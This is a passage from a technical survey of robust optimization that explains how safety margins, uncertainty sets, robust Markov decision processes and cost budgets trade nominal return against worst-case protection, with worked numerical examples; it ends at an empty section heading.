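Soyster (1973), in *Convex Programming with Set-Inclusive Constraints and Applications to Inexact Linear Programming*, proposed allowing only decisions that satisfy the constraints for every possible value of the data. When each coefficient has its own range, this means adding a safety margin to the left-hand side:

(a_1·x_1 + … + a_n·x_n) + (â_1·x_1 + … + â_n·x_n) ≤ b

The result is another linear programme, no harder to solve than the first. The decisions that satisfy the stricter constraint form the restricted class.

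Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, in *Robust Solutions of Uncertain Linear Programs*, call this approach extremely conservative because it protects against every coefficient taking its worst value at once. Suppose a constraint has 200 uncertain terms, each able to add or subtract up to 1. Full protection requires a margin of 200. If the errors are independent and symmetric, they mostly cancel, and the standard deviation of their sum is at most √200, or about 14.

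### Ellipsoidal protection

Ben-Tal and Nemirovski's margin makes use of this cancellation. They replace the sum of the possible errors with

θ·√(â_1²·x_1² + … + â_n²·x_n²)

where the decision-maker chooses θ. For independent errors, distributed symmetrically around zero within their ranges, the probability of violating the constraint is at most exp(−θ²/2). A bound of 1% requires θ ≈ 3.03, which reduces the margin in the example from 200 to about 43.

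This margin protects against every list of coefficients inside an ellipsoid around the nominal values, but the ellipsoid may contain no outcome that can occur. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski consider errors that always equal +â_j or −â_j, each with probability ½. With θ = 6 and more than 36 coefficients, every possible outcome lies outside the ellipsoid, yet the probability of a violation is below one in ten million. The protection comes entirely from errors cancelling each other, so it disappears if they stop cancelling.

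*Robust optimization* (Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, 2002) compares the two margins on the design of an antenna made of 40 concentric rings. The designer chooses a weight for each ring so that the antenna responds almost uniformly to signals from nearly overhead and as little as possible to signals from lower angles. Real components never match the chosen weights exactly, so both protected designs allow for errors of up to 0.1%. The table gives the largest unwanted response, with ranges over 100 simulated antennas.

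| Design | No errors | Errors up to 0.1% | Errors up to 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 0.018 | 97 to 536 | 2,469 to 11,552 |
| Ellipsoidal protection | 0.065 | 0.0653 to 0.0657 | 0.0657 to 0.0712 |
| Full protection | 0.110 | 0.1095 to 0.1099 | 0.1077 to 0.1151 |

Lower values are better, so the price of robustness is an increase of 0.047 for ellipsoidal protection and 0.092 for full protection. Both are far smaller than the harm that errors do to the nominal design. With errors of 2%, twenty times what it was built for, the ellipsoidal design violated a constraint by at most 0.009, and the fully protected design violated none.

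The drawback is the square root, which makes the problem non-linear. Modern solvers handle large problems of this kind, but requiring some quantities to be whole numbers makes these problems harder to solve.

### The protection level Γ

Bertsimas and Sim (2004), in *The Price of Robustness*, proposed a margin that also relies on cancellation but keeps the problem linear. The decision-maker chooses a protection level Γ between 0 and n, the number of uncertain coefficients in the constraint. The margin covers the worst case in which Γ coefficients take their least favorable values and the others stay at their nominal values. If Γ is not a whole number, one more coefficient moves part of the way to its least favorable value. Setting Γ = 0 gives the nominal problem, and Γ = n gives Soyster's.

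For example, suppose four coefficients could add 5, 3, 2 and 1 hours to a production plan. The margin is 5 hours at Γ = 1, 8 at Γ = 2, 9 at Γ = 2.5 and 11 at Γ = 4.

The coefficients that matter most depend on the plan, so the margin is itself the answer to a maximisation problem inside the constraint. Bertsimas and Sim remove it using duality:

1. Write e_j = â_j·x_j for the most that coefficient j can add. The margin is the maximum of u_1·e_1 + … + u_n·e_n, where each u_j is between 0 and 1 and their sum is at most Γ.
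2. For a fixed plan, this is a small linear programme. Every linear programme has a dual, a second problem with the same optimal value. Here the dual is to minimise Γ·z + p_1 + … + p_n, subject to z + p_j ≥ e_j for every j, with z and all the p_j non-negative.
3. Any z and p_j that satisfy these conditions give a total at least as large as the margin. If nominal use plus that total is at most b, the plan is therefore protected.
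4. Conversely, if a plan is protected, the solution of the dual supplies suitable values of z and p_j. The solver can therefore choose x, z and p together, and every constraint is linear.

In the example with Γ = 2.5, the dual solution is z = 2 with p = (3, 1, 0, 0), for a total of 2.5·2 + 4 = 9.

The method also works when quantities must be whole numbers. Fairbrother, Goerigk and Zeng (2026), in *Constructing Data-Driven Budgeted Uncertainty Sets for Robust Optimization*, point out that if a problem of choosing among discrete options, such as routes through a network, can be solved efficiently when costs are known, it can still be solved efficiently when costs vary within a budget like Γ. Protecting against an arbitrary list of cost scenarios instead makes every non-trivial problem of this type NP-hard.

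A plan protected at level Γ comes with two guarantees. First, it never violates the constraint if at most Γ coefficients change, whatever the reason for the change. Second, if all the coefficients may change but their errors are independent and symmetric, then

probability of violation ≤ exp(−Γ²/2n)

Bertsimas and Sim also prove a tighter bound based on the binomial distribution. It is roughly the probability that, in n tosses of a fair coin, heads outnumber tails by at least Γ. For n = 200, a bound of 1% requires Γ = 33.9, or about 117 heads. The exponential bound requires Γ ≈ 42.9.

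Protecting against 17% of the coefficients moving fully in the wrong direction is enough to reduce the risk of violating the constraint to 1%. The necessary Γ grows roughly like √n, so this share falls as the number of uncertain coefficients rises. With 2,000 coefficients, it is about 5%. With five, it is 100%, because the chance of all five moving in the wrong direction can be about 3%, the same as five coin tosses all coming up heads, which is above the 1% target. The bounds apply to one constraint at a time. With ten constraints, each bounded at 1%, the probability of violating at least one can be as high as 10%.

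### The price of a little more protection

The same calculation gives a marginal price. If the optimal solution is unique and has no ties among its constraints, the optimum changes with Γ at the rate

−z\*·q\*

where z\* is the optimal value of z and q\* is the extra value the decision-maker would gain from one more unit of b. The first factor measures how quickly the required margin grows with Γ, and the second measures the value of the capacity that the margin uses up. In the four-coefficient example, z\* = 2 at Γ = 2.5. If an extra machine hour were worth 1.5, raising Γ by 0.1 would lower the optimum by about 2 × 1.5 × 0.1 = 0.3. A solver normally reports both factors, so the marginal price requires no further optimisation.

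The formula holds only for small changes. In the example, the margin grows by 3 per unit of Γ just below Γ = 2 and by 2 per unit just above it. For a larger change, the decision-maker should solve the problem again.

### Results for a knapsack, a portfolio and PILOT4

Bertsimas and Sim first tested the method on a knapsack problem, in which one chooses items to maximise total value without exceeding a weight limit. They generated 200 items with nominal weights of 20 to 29 and set the limit at 4,000. Each true weight could differ from its nominal weight by up to 10%. The items' values were certain, so the price of robustness is exactly the fall in the optimal total value.

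| Γ | Bound on probability of overload | Best value | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53% | 5,592 | 0 |
| 36.8 | 0.57% | 5,506 | 1.54% |
| 82.0 | 0.0000005% | 5,408 | 3.3% |
| 200 | 0 | 5,283 | 5.5% |

The loss under full protection is well below 10%, presumably because the solver leaves out the items with the least value for their weight. Most of the useful protection requires a much smaller loss. Going from no protection to a 0.57% bound lowers the value by 86. Going from Γ = 82 to full protection lowers it by 125 and eliminates a risk of about five in a billion, if the errors are independent.

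The second test used a portfolio problem from Ben-Tal and Nemirovski. An investor divides one unit of money among 150 shares whose expected returns rise steadily from 1.150 to 1.200, while their possible deviations rise from about 0.024 to 0.290. The nominally best decision is to put everything into the last share, which loses 9% or gains 49% with equal probability.

Setting Γ = 15 in Bertsimas and Sim's portfolio lowered the expected return by 0.028, from 1.200 to 1.172, and raised the lowest return in their simulations by 0.210, from 0.911 to 1.121. The simulations may make the formal guarantee look stronger than it is. For Γ = 15 and n = 150, the binomial bound on the probability that the return falls below the level the optimisation is meant to secure is about 13%. The worst possible return is also lower than the lowest simulated one, because a simulation with independent returns almost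 never produces 150 bad results at once.

Other protection methods give different portfolios for the same data. With ellipsoidal protection at θ = 1.5, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski's solution divides the money equally among all 150 shares. Its expected return is about 1.18, and it returned at least 1.11 in all 3,600 of their simulations. Full protection puts everything into the first share, which gives an expected return of 1.150 and guarantees at least 1.127.

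For PILOT4, Bertsimas and Sim assumed errors of up to 2% and found that full protection made the optimum about 7% worse. Partial protection that reduced the violation bound to around 1% worsened it almost as much, because each constraint contains few uncertain coefficients. The constraint described earlier has 27, so a 1% bound requires Γ of about 13, nearly half of them. Only seven of these coefficients multiply non-zero quantities at the nominal optimum, and the three largest terms account for 84% of the total possible error, so protecting against just those three would already require 84% of the full margin.

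Full protection can still have little effect on the optimum if the errors are small. In *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data*, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2000) studied 90 problems from the NETLIB library, which includes PILOT4. According to Ben-Tal and colleagues, protection against errors of 0.1% worsened the optimum by less than 1% in every problem. The assumed size of the errors can therefore matter more than the choice between full and partial protection.

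### From one decision to a class of policies

Restrictions on an agent's policies also have adjustable settings like Γ, such as the risk threshold of a shield, the limit of a cost budget, or the permitted distance from a reference policy. Designers can compute the best nominal return at several settings and plot the price against the amount of protection. The slope of this curve is a marginal price, like the Lagrange multiplier on a safety cost. The curve is more informative than a single measurement, because an evaluator who tested the knapsack only under full protection would report a price of 5.5% and miss the option of almost complete protection for 1.54%.

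Curves drawn under the nominal model alone can still mislead. Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis (2010), in *Theory and applications of Robust Optimization*, used 300 past monthly returns for ten assets to plot expected return against the probability of losing money. They compared three robust methods with an exact method that minimised the probability of loss under the historical distribution. When future returns followed the historical data exactly, the exact method did best, but its loss probability was at most 2 to 3 percentage points lower than that of the better robust methods. The portfolios based on a budget like Γ were often too cautious.

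The researchers then changed each historical return at random by up to 1% or 2%. With changes of up to 1%, the probability of loss for the exact method's portfolios rose by as much as 5 to 6 percentage points. With changes of up to 2%, at least one robust method always did better than the exact method. The curve for the Γ-type portfolios hardly moved, even with changes of up to 5%. A designer who looked only at the first set of curves would have rejected the Γ-type method, which was the least affected by errors in the model.

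Policies also differ from single decisions because they react to what happens. A fixed plan to ship 5 units always satisfies the constraint that shipments cannot be negative, but if the plan is to ship 5 units plus twice the error in the demand forecast, an error of −3 gives a shipment of −1. *Overfitting in Adaptive Robust Optimization* (2025) identifies this as a general problem, because adaptive decisions make previously certain constraints depend on uncertain data. It recommends using sets that cover every possible outcome for hard constraints like this one, and keeping probabilistic guarantees for constraints where a backup can absorb some violations. For an agent that acts many times, designers must also decide whether to assume that errors persist from one step to the next, because this affects the worst-case return.

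### When errors have a common cause

The probability bounds apply to policies only if the errors are independent and symmetric. Suppose all the items in the knapsack problem were weighed on a scale that reads 5% too low. At Γ = 36.8, the margin is at most 36.8 × 2.9, or about 107 units of weight. The scale error alone adds around 195, so a knapsack filled nearly to its protected limit would be too heavy, even though the probability of overload was 0.57% according to the bound. Full protection would be enough, because it allows for every weight being 10% too low.

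A common cause can also change which decision is best. If a crash pushed all 150 shares to the bottom of their ranges, the equally divided portfolio would return about 0.98. The fully protected portfolio would still return 1.127, though it looks needlessly cautious when returns are independent.

An adversary is an even clearer problem for the bounds because it deliberately chooses the most harmful errors. Fairbrother and colleagues describe Γ as an adversary's budget for attacking coefficients. If the adversary can change no more than Γ of them, the first guarantee holds with certainty. Without such a limit, a calculation about coin tosses gives no guarantee, and designers need full protection or some other reason to believe that the attack is limited.

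Bertsimas and Sim partly address this problem with a model for correlated data. They describe each coefficient as its nominal value plus the effects of several underlying sources:

true a_j = a_j + g_1j·η_1 + g_2j·η_2 + …

Each η_k is an independent, symmetric error between −1 and 1, and g_kj measures how strongly source k affects coefficient j. Γ now limits the number of sources that move against the decision, and the number of sources replaces n in the bounds. In the knapsack problem, the scale would be one source and the individual weighing errors another 200. Since the scale has by far the largest effect, the margin would cover it first, and the same Γ of 36.8 would protect against the scale's full error and the largest individual errors.

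This works only if the designers know about the scale. They have to list the common causes, estimate their effects, and be right that the causes are independent. If a few causes produce nearly all of the error, partial protection saves little, for the same reason as in PILOT4. With five sources, a 1% bound again requires full protection. The model also doesn't help against an attacker who can control several sources at once.

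Bounds that do not assume independence are much weaker. Goldberg, Poss and Shtern (2025), in *Smooth Uncertainty Sets*, cite one that needs only the means, variances and correlations of the errors. If the errors are uncorrelated and each has a standard deviation of 1, a 1% bound requires protection against every combination of errors within a distance of about 10 from the nominal values, compared with about 3 for independent errors of +1 or −1. If 200 errors of +1 or −1 always move together, the required distance is about 141. The farthest possible outcome is √200, or about 14, from the nominal values, so in this case the bound offers no improvement over full protection.

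Goldberg and colleagues also propose another kind of set, which limits how far related coefficients can differ from each other. For example, travel times on neighbouring stretches of road are related because a traffic jam on one usually slows the next. Experts can often judge such differences even when there is too little data to estimate correlations. Such a set still includes the case where all the coefficients get worse together, but excludes implausible cases where one road is blocked and the next is empty.

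Designers must also choose the ranges and Γ. Fairbrother and colleagues say that a principled way to do this from data is still "largely unknown", more than 20 years after Bertsimas and Sim's work. They start from a list of observed cost scenarios and look for ranges and a Γ that approximate it well. In one illustration, the resulting decision's worst cost over the observed scenarios is at most 1.56 times the lowest achievable worst cost. This guarantee holds for any correlation among the observed costs, but it does not cover scenarios worse than those in the data.

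## Tracing nominal and worst-case return over many steps

An agent faces uncertainty at every step, whereas a fixed production plan faces it only once. An error in a transition probability changes the next state, which changes the actions that follow and the errors that matter later. Computing a policy's worst-case return therefore requires specifying which errors can occur together in different states.

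### Robust Markov decision processes and rectangularity

A robust Markov decision process (MDP) has a set of possible models, called an uncertainty set, instead of a single model. The standard aim is to maximise J_W, as if an imaginary opponent called nature picked the worst model in the set for the agent's policy.

Since the problem is intractable for general uncertainty sets, most methods assume rectangularity. Nature then chooses the transition probabilities separately in each state, so its choice in one state does not limit its choice in another. Under a stronger version, it also chooses separately for each action. The best worst-case return V(s) from state s then satisfies

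V(s) = max over actions a of { r(s, a) + γ · min over p in P(s, a) of E_p[V(next state)] }

where P(s, a) contains the possible next-state distributions after action a. To solve this equation, one starts with any guess for V and applies the right-hand side repeatedly, which shrinks the largest error by at least a factor of γ each time. The inner minimum is a small calculation, like the one in the first section that found the good state's lowest possible probability.

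The choice of uncertainty set can matter more than the choice of policy. In Grand-Clément's two-button example at γ = 0.9, an agent with memory can guarantee about 4.29 when the set contains just the two wirings. If the set instead allows any fixed probability p that the left button leads to the good state, with probability 1 − p for the right button, the worst case is p = ½. Each press is then a coin toss whatever the agent remembers, and the best guarantee falls to 2.37. If the probabilities for the two buttons can vary separately, both buttons lead to the bad state in the worst case, and the guarantee is 0. Banning memory therefore doesn't lower the best guarantee for either of the larger sets, although it lowers it substantially when the set contains just the two wirings.

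Rectangularity resembles Soyster's full protection because it lets every state be at its worst at the same time. Suppose a courier cycles out and back in a wind that blows the same way all day. A headwind adds 10 minutes to a leg and a tailwind saves 8, so the wind adds 2 minutes to the round trip. A rectangular set that treats the two legs as separate states also allows a headwind on both, which adds 20 minutes. A policy that protects against a headwind on both legs gives up nominal return to avoid something that can't happen.

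### The whole curve when only rewards are uncertain

A designer who maximises J_W treats the nominal model as just another member of the uncertainty set. Xu and Mannor (2006), in *The Robustness-Performance Tradeoff in Markov Decision Processes*, keep both returns in the objective and maximise

λ·J_0(π) + (1 − λ)·J_W(π)

for every weight λ from 0 to 1. They call a policy Pareto efficient if it has the highest nominal return among all policies with the same worst-case return, and they show that every efficient policy maximises this sum for some λ. Plotting the nominal return of these policies against their worst-case return gives a curve.

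The curve also measures how much a restriction reduces nominal return. A rule that admits only policies with J_W of at least w defines a restricted class, and the curve gives the best nominal return in that class for each w. It can serve as a benchmark for other safety architectures too. If the best policy that a shield allows lies below the curve, some other policy offers the same worst-case return with a higher nominal return.

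If the transition probabilities are known and only the rewards are uncertain, Xu and Mannor can compute the whole curve at once:

1. They describe a policy by x(s, a), the expected discounted number of times it takes action a in state s. The possible values of x satisfy linear equations that match departures from each state with arrivals. These equations contain no rewards, so uncertain rewards do not affect them.
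2. The nominal return is the sum of r(s, a)·x(s, a) over all states and actions, which is linear in x.
3. For the worst-case return, nature picks the rewards in each state that minimise that state's contribution. This is a small linear programme, and replacing it with its dual, as Bertsimas and Sim did for their margin, makes the worst-case return linear too.
4. Each λ now gives a linear programme with the same constraints and a different objective, and each has an optimal solution at a corner of the same region. The algorithm starts at the worst-case optimum and moves between neighbouring corners. At each move, it takes the step that gains the most nominal return per unit of worst-case return lost, and it stops when no step gains any.

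This technique is called parametric linear programming. It can take exponentially many moves in theory, but Xu and Mannor report that it works well in practice.

The three policies from the first section had nominal and worst-case returns of 100 and −400 for A, 94 and 60 for B, and 70 and 70 for C. Moving from C to B gains 24 in nominal return and loses 10 in worst-case return, or 2.4 gained per unit lost. Moving straight from C to A gains only 0.06 per unit lost, so the algorithm goes to B first. The last move, from B to A, gains 6 and loses 460. Comparing the weighted sums, where λ is the weight on nominal return, C is best for λ below 0.29, B for λ between 0.29 and 0.987, and A above that. Designers who disagree widely about λ would therefore still mostly agree on B.

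The calculation is even simpler when each reward can vary separately by up to δ(s, a) in either direction. In the worst case, every reward is at its lower end, so the weighted sum is the ordinary return of an MDP in which each reward is lower by (1 − λ)·δ(s, a). This penalizes actions with uncertain rewards, and any standard MDP solver can maximize the result.

Xu and Mannor's computational example has this form, with costs in place of rewards. In each period, an operator either replaces a machine at a known cost or keeps it running, which may wear it further. Both the running cost and the uncertainty about it rise with wear, so the surcharge favours earlier replacement. The ends of their curve are:

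| Policy | Nominal cost | Worst-case cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal optimum (λ = 1) | 16.79 | 29.28 |
| Worst-case optimum (λ = 0) | 18.76 | 25.68 |

Full protection raises the nominal cost by 1.97, about 12%, and lowers the worst-case cost by 3.60, an average reduction of 1.83 per unit of extra nominal cost. Because the trade-off curve comes from a linear programme, each further unit of nominal cost lowers the worst-case cost by the same amount or less. The reduction per unit is therefore at least 1.83 near the nominal optimum and at most 1.83 near the worst-case optimum.

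Xu and Mannor then simulated each policy 300 times, drawing running costs uniformly from their ranges. The nominal costs were the true averages in these simulations, so the nominal model was correct on average. Policies chosen mainly for their nominal cost did well on the mean but worse on measures that penalise large deviations heavily. Part of the benefit of considering the worst case was therefore a smaller spread of outcomes, which would also show up in a tail measure such as CVaR.

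### Uncertain transitions can make memory necessary

The method fails when the transition probabilities are uncertain. Xu and Mannor show this with a small example in which the best compromise between nominal and worst-case return requires a policy with memory.

An agent starts by moving to state U or state L, with probability ½ each. From U, the agent gets a final reward of 10 under the nominal model, but nature can send it to a junction instead. From L, the agent always reaches the junction. There it chooses between a safe action worth 5 and a risky action worth 8 under the nominal model and 4 in the worst case.

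| Choice at the junction | Nominal return | Worst-case return | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 7.5 | 5 | 12.5 |
| Always risky | 9 | 4 | 13 |
| Safe after U, risky after L | 9 | 4.5 | 13.5 |

With equal weights, the best policy requires the agent to remember how it reached the junction. An agent that arrives from U has learned that the nominal model is false, because under that model the move from U to the junction never happens. The risky action's nominal value of 8 therefore no longer matters. An agent that arrives from L has not learned whether the nominal model is false, so both the nominal and worst-case values still matter.

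Maximizing either return alone requires no memory here. Always taking the risky action gives the highest nominal return, and always taking the safe action gives the highest worst-case return. State-by-state calculation fails only for the weighted sum of the two, which combines expectations under two different models. How much each model matters at the junction depends on the route taken to reach it, which the current state does not record. Xu and Mannor conclude that the general problem is intractable.

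Designers who forbid memory can still look for the best compromises among memoryless policies. In *Multi-Objective Approaches to Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Parameters*, Scheftelowitsch, Buchholz and colleagues (2018) consider policies that always take the same action in the same state. They compare each policy's worst, average and best case, and keep every policy that no other policy matches or beats in all three. Their exact algorithm starts from any policy, changes the action in one state at a time, and discards dominated policies as it goes.

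The number of policies left can grow exponentially. A problem with 30 states and two actions has over a billion candidates, so Scheftelowitsch and colleagues also developed a faster heuristic whose results are likely, but not certain, to be efficient. They argue that a long computation can still be worthwhile if the decision problem rarely changes and the policy will be used for a long time.

### How large the worst-case gain is

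Goyal and Grand-Clement (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, measured how much nominal return worst-case optimal policies lose, and how much worst-case return they gain, under two kinds of uncertainty set. In a rectangular set, the transition probabilities vary independently from state to state. In a factor model, the transition probabilities in all states are fixed mixtures of a few uncertain underlying distributions, so a change to one distribution can affect many states. The factor model suits their medical example, where a patient's genetics may influence how every stage of an illness develops.

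The experiments used a machine-replacement problem with ten states and a treatment problem in which a doctor chooses a drug dose for a patient in one of five states of health. Returns are scaled so that the highest nominal return in each problem is 100. The table gives the price and benefit when the state-by-state transition probabilities or the underlying distributions can be distorted by up to 0.09.

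| Problem | Uncertainty set | Price | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | Separate states | 2.19 | 1.16 |
| Machine | Factor model | 0 | 0 |
| Treatment | Separate states | 10.44 | 7.18 |
| Treatment | Factor model | 7.08 | 0.93 |

For the machine under the factor model, the worst-case optimal policy is the same as the nominal one. In the other three rows, the robust policy loses more nominal return than it gains in worst-case return. The same is true at the smaller distortions tested, whenever the robust policy loses any nominal return. These policies would be worthwhile only if worst-case conditions were more likely than nominal ones. The two kinds of set differ in size as well as shape, and neither contains the other, so we cannot attribute the whole difference between the rows to rectangularity.

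Goyal and Grand-Clement also tested the policies on 10,000 randomly perturbed models. In the treatment problem with distortions of up to 0.05, the factor-model policy had the same nominal and worst-case return as the nominal optimum. When the errors in the transition probabilities were independent, it averaged 82.1, while the policy for the separate-states set averaged 74.5. The more cautious separate-states policy did worse under the nominal model and typical errors, and better only against errors chosen to do the most harm.

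The gain can also be very large. Panaganti and Kalathil (2022), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, prove that there is a robust MDP with two models in which the nominal policy's worst-case return is at least c/(1 − γ) below the best achievable worst-case return, for some positive constant c. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so no return can exceed 1/(1 − γ), and the shortfall is at least a fraction c of that maximum however long the horizon.

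An irreversible choice is a simple example of such growth. Suppose an agent picks one of two doors and then stays in the room behind it forever. The first room gives a reward of 1 per step under the nominal model and 0 under the alternative, while the second gives 0.9 under both. Locking the first door lowers nominal return by 0.9 and raises worst-case return by 8.1 at γ = 0.9. At γ = 0.99, the loss is 9.9 and the gain is 89.1. The longer horizon multiplies both by 11, so the gain is still nine times the loss.

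Panaganti and Kalathil's theorem proves that such problems exist, but not that they are common. Their experiments showed the difference in quite ordinary tasks. In one, a simulated gambler bet on coin flips until reaching $100 or losing everything. The ordinary policy was computed for a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. As they lowered the probability of heads, its success rate dropped drastically, while the robust policy did consistently better. They found the same advantage when an agent crossing a frozen lake slipped more often than in its nominal model.

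Taşkesen, Iancu and colleagues (2025) found a more favourable trade-off in *Optimality of Linear Policies in Distributionally Robust Linear Quadratic Control*. They study systems whose state changes linearly, with costs that are quadratic in the state and the control input. The agent sees only noisy measurements, and the noise can follow any distribution within a distance ρ of the nominal one. They plot a nominal gap and a worst-case gap against ρ. The nominal gap is the extra cost of the robust policy under the nominal distribution. The worst-case gap is the extra cost of the nominal policy when each policy is evaluated under its own worst-case distribution. These gaps are the price and benefit as defined here, with costs in place of rewards. As ρ rose from 0 to 10, the worst-case gap became much larger while the nominal gap stayed small.

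The structure of the problem explains much of this. Taşkesen and colleagues prove that the worst-case noise is larger than the nominal noise, so the robust policy is the optimal policy for a noisier system. It differs from the nominal policy only in how it estimates the state from measurements. If the agent could observe the state perfectly and the noise averaged zero, the two policies would be identical and both gaps would vanish. The systems in this experiment also had only two state variables and ran for two steps, and without control or noise the state shrank to less than a fifth of its size at each step. Mistakes had little time to accumulate, so the small loss from robustness may not carry over to longer or less stable tasks.

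### Worst-case optima that waste return

Maximising worst-case return can produce a policy that earns less than it could in every other case. Suppose the three-policy example had a fourth policy, D, with a nominal return of 85 and an off-nominal return of 70. Its worst-case return is 70, the same as C's, so an algorithm that maximises only J_W might select either one. But C returns 70 under both models, so D is better under the nominal model and equally good under the other. An evaluator who got C would report that the protection lowers nominal return by 30, although D gives the same protection and lowers it by only 15.

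Iancu and Trichakis (2014), in *Pareto Efficiency in Robust Optimization*, point out that ordinary robust optimization can produce dominated solutions of this kind. They propose methods for checking whether a worst-case optimal solution is dominated and for finding one that is not. Both methods require solving a problem of the same complexity as the original robust problem, so they add little computation.

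For a linear problem, the repair can take two stages. The designer first computes the highest worst-case return, then maximises the nominal return among the policies that achieve it. If the nominal data lie strictly inside the uncertainty set, no policy dominates the result. A dominating policy would be at least as good for all data in the set and better for some, so the difference between the two returns would never be negative on the set and would be positive somewhere in it. Because this difference is linear in the data, it would then be positive at every interior point. The dominating policy would therefore have a higher nominal return, which contradicts the second stage. If the nominal data lie on the edge of the set, the designer can maximise the return at some interior point in the second stage instead.

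The argument covers MDPs with uncertain rewards, where returns are linear in the rewards. Xu and Mannor's algorithm includes this repair, because when several policies tie for the best worst-case return, it starts from the one with the best nominal return. *Pareto Robust Optimization on Euclidean Vector Spaces* (Adelhütte, Biefel and colleagues, 2021) extends the theory beyond linear programmes. It proves that finding an undominated solution remains tractable for robust semidefinite programmes, a broader class in which the unknowns can form matrices.

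In tests on portfolios, inventories and project schedules, Iancu and Trichakis found that undominated solutions could do significantly better than those from standard robust methods. Using them keeps the worst-case return at its maximum, so there is little reason not to. If the price of robustness is measured without them, the result is only an upper limit.

Grand-Clément notes that a policy that is optimal from a given starting state need not act sensibly in states it never visits. Over many steps, a worst-case optimal policy could therefore also waste return by acting badly in states that the agent reaches only when conditions are better than the worst case. Under rectangularity, designers can avoid this by solving the equation for V in every state, which gives a policy with the best worst-case return from each one. For general uncertainty sets, such a policy may not exist.

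### Comparing policies inside each model

A worst-case objective can also give too much weight to conditions that no policy can do much about. For example, a shop's current policy might return 50 in a normal year and −100 in a recession, while a cautious alternative returns 0 and −99. The alternative has the higher worst-case return, so a designer who maximised J_W would choose it, giving up 50 in a normal year to gain 1 in a recession.

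Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, compare each policy with a baseline policy π_B inside the same model. They look for the policy π that maximises

min over models M of { J_M(π) − J_M(π_B) }

where J_M is the expected return under model M. The cautious shop policy scores −50, because that is its result relative to the current policy in a normal year. The current policy scores 0 against itself, so this method would keep it.

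The baseline always scores 0, so the best score is never negative, and the chosen policy is at least as good as the baseline under every model in the set. We can also treat this guarantee as a restriction to policies that score at least 0. The restriction lowers the best achievable nominal return by at most J_0(π_0) − J_0(π_B), because the baseline always satisfies it.

The comparison can also accept good policies that a cruder test rejects. A common test accepts a new policy only if its lowest return over the set of models is at least the baseline's highest. Petrik and colleagues describe a problem with one state whose transitions are known exactly and another whose transitions are very uncertain. The baseline acts suboptimally in the known state and optimally in the uncertain one, and its return can be anywhere from −10 to 10. The optimal policy earns 1 more than the baseline in every model,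 so comparing the two within each model favors it. But its return runs from −9 to 11, and the common test rejects it because −9 is less than 10. That test would reject even the baseline compared with itself.

This score cannot exceed 0 for any policy if the set includes even one model under which all policies return the same amount, however much a policy improves on the baseline under the other models. Many policies may then tie at 0, and designers still need a second stage, like the one for dominated solutions, to choose among them.

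The best score may also require a randomised policy. In another example from Petrik and colleagues, one action beats the baseline by 1 under the first of two models and equals it under the second, while another action does the reverse. Either action alone guarantees an improvement of 0, but choosing between them with a fair coin guarantees ½. A safety rule that required predictable, deterministic behaviour would therefore reduce the guaranteed improvement from ½ to 0.

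Baseline regret is harder to compute than worst-case return because the choice of model affects both the policy's return and the baseline's. Petrik and colleagues prove that minimizing baseline regret is NP-hard even under the stronger form of rectangularity, and so is finding the worst model for a single fixed policy. If the transitions that follow the baseline's actions are known exactly, the baseline's return is the same under every model, and the problem reduces to an ordinary robust MDP.

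Their practical algorithm therefore assumes that those transitions contain no error. This assumption is often reasonable, because companies usually collect their data while running the baseline. When it is wrong, the guarantee of doing at least as well as the baseline no longer strictly holds.

They tested the algorithm on a simulated website, where a policy guided customers through a grid of states, and on a battery that bought and sold energy at fluctuating prices. On the website task, a policy computed as if the estimated model were accurate could be significantly worse than the baseline when samples were few. The new algorithm reliably improved on the baseline, and with few samples it did much better than the other methods because it departed from the baseline only where the model was accurate. It also did best in most of the battery tests, though each result was an average of only five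 runs.

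## Pricing a safety budget by its average and its tail

Worst-case methods protect an agent against errors in its model, but even with a perfect model, bad luck can lead an agent into harm. Designers often limit this harm with a cost budget, also called a safety budget. Standard theory gives the price of such a budget per unit of cost. But the usual budget limits only the average cost, so an agent can stay within it overall and still far exceed it in its worst episodes.

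### The Lagrange multiplier as a price

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is an MDP with a second signal, a safety cost of zero or more at each step, and a budget d. If J_C(π) is a policy's expected total cost, the problem is to

maximise J_0(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

Write R(d) for the highest return that the budget allows. Most algorithms replace the hard limit with a penalty and work with the Lagrangian:

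L(π, λ) = J_0(π) − λ·(J_C(π) − d)

The Lagrange multiplier λ, which is never negative, is the amount of return that the agent gives up for each unit of cost. At its optimal value, it equals the return lost per unit of budget removed:

1. If a policy is within budget, the bracket is zero or negative, so L is at least the policy's return. For every λ, the maximum of L over all policies is therefore at least R(d).
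2. The optimal multiplier λ\* makes this maximum as small as possible. If the maximum then equals R(d), the problem has zero duality gap.
3. In that case, every policy π satisfies J_0(π) ≤ R(d) + λ\*·(J_C(π) − d).
4. Apply this to the best policy under another budget d′. Its cost is at most d′, so R(d′) ≤ R(d) + λ\*·(d′ − d).

Removing one unit of budget therefore lowers the best return by at least λ\*, and adding one raises it by at most λ\*. If the curve R has no kink at d, small steps in either direction change the best return by λ\* per unit.

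Suppose policy A returns 100 at a cost of 50, policy B returns 80 at a cost of 10, and the budget is 25. A exceeds the budget, and B leaves 15 of it unused. An agent that picks A with probability w at the start of each episode, and B otherwise, has an expected cost of 10 + 40w, which reaches 25 at w = 0.375. Its expected return is then 80 + 20 × 0.375 = 87.5, so the budget reduces the return by 12.5 from A's 100.

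At λ = 0.5, the Lagrangian is 87.5 for both policies. It is 90 for A at λ = 0.4 and 89 for B at λ = 0.6, so the larger of the two policies' values is smallest at λ = 0.5. Lowering the budget from 50 to 25 removes 25 units at 0.5 each, which gives the full price of 12.5.

A and B tie at λ = 0.5, so the multiplier does not determine which policy an algorithm that maximises L will return. It might return A, which uses twice the budget, or B, which earns 7.5 less reward than the budget allows.

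### When the price is exact

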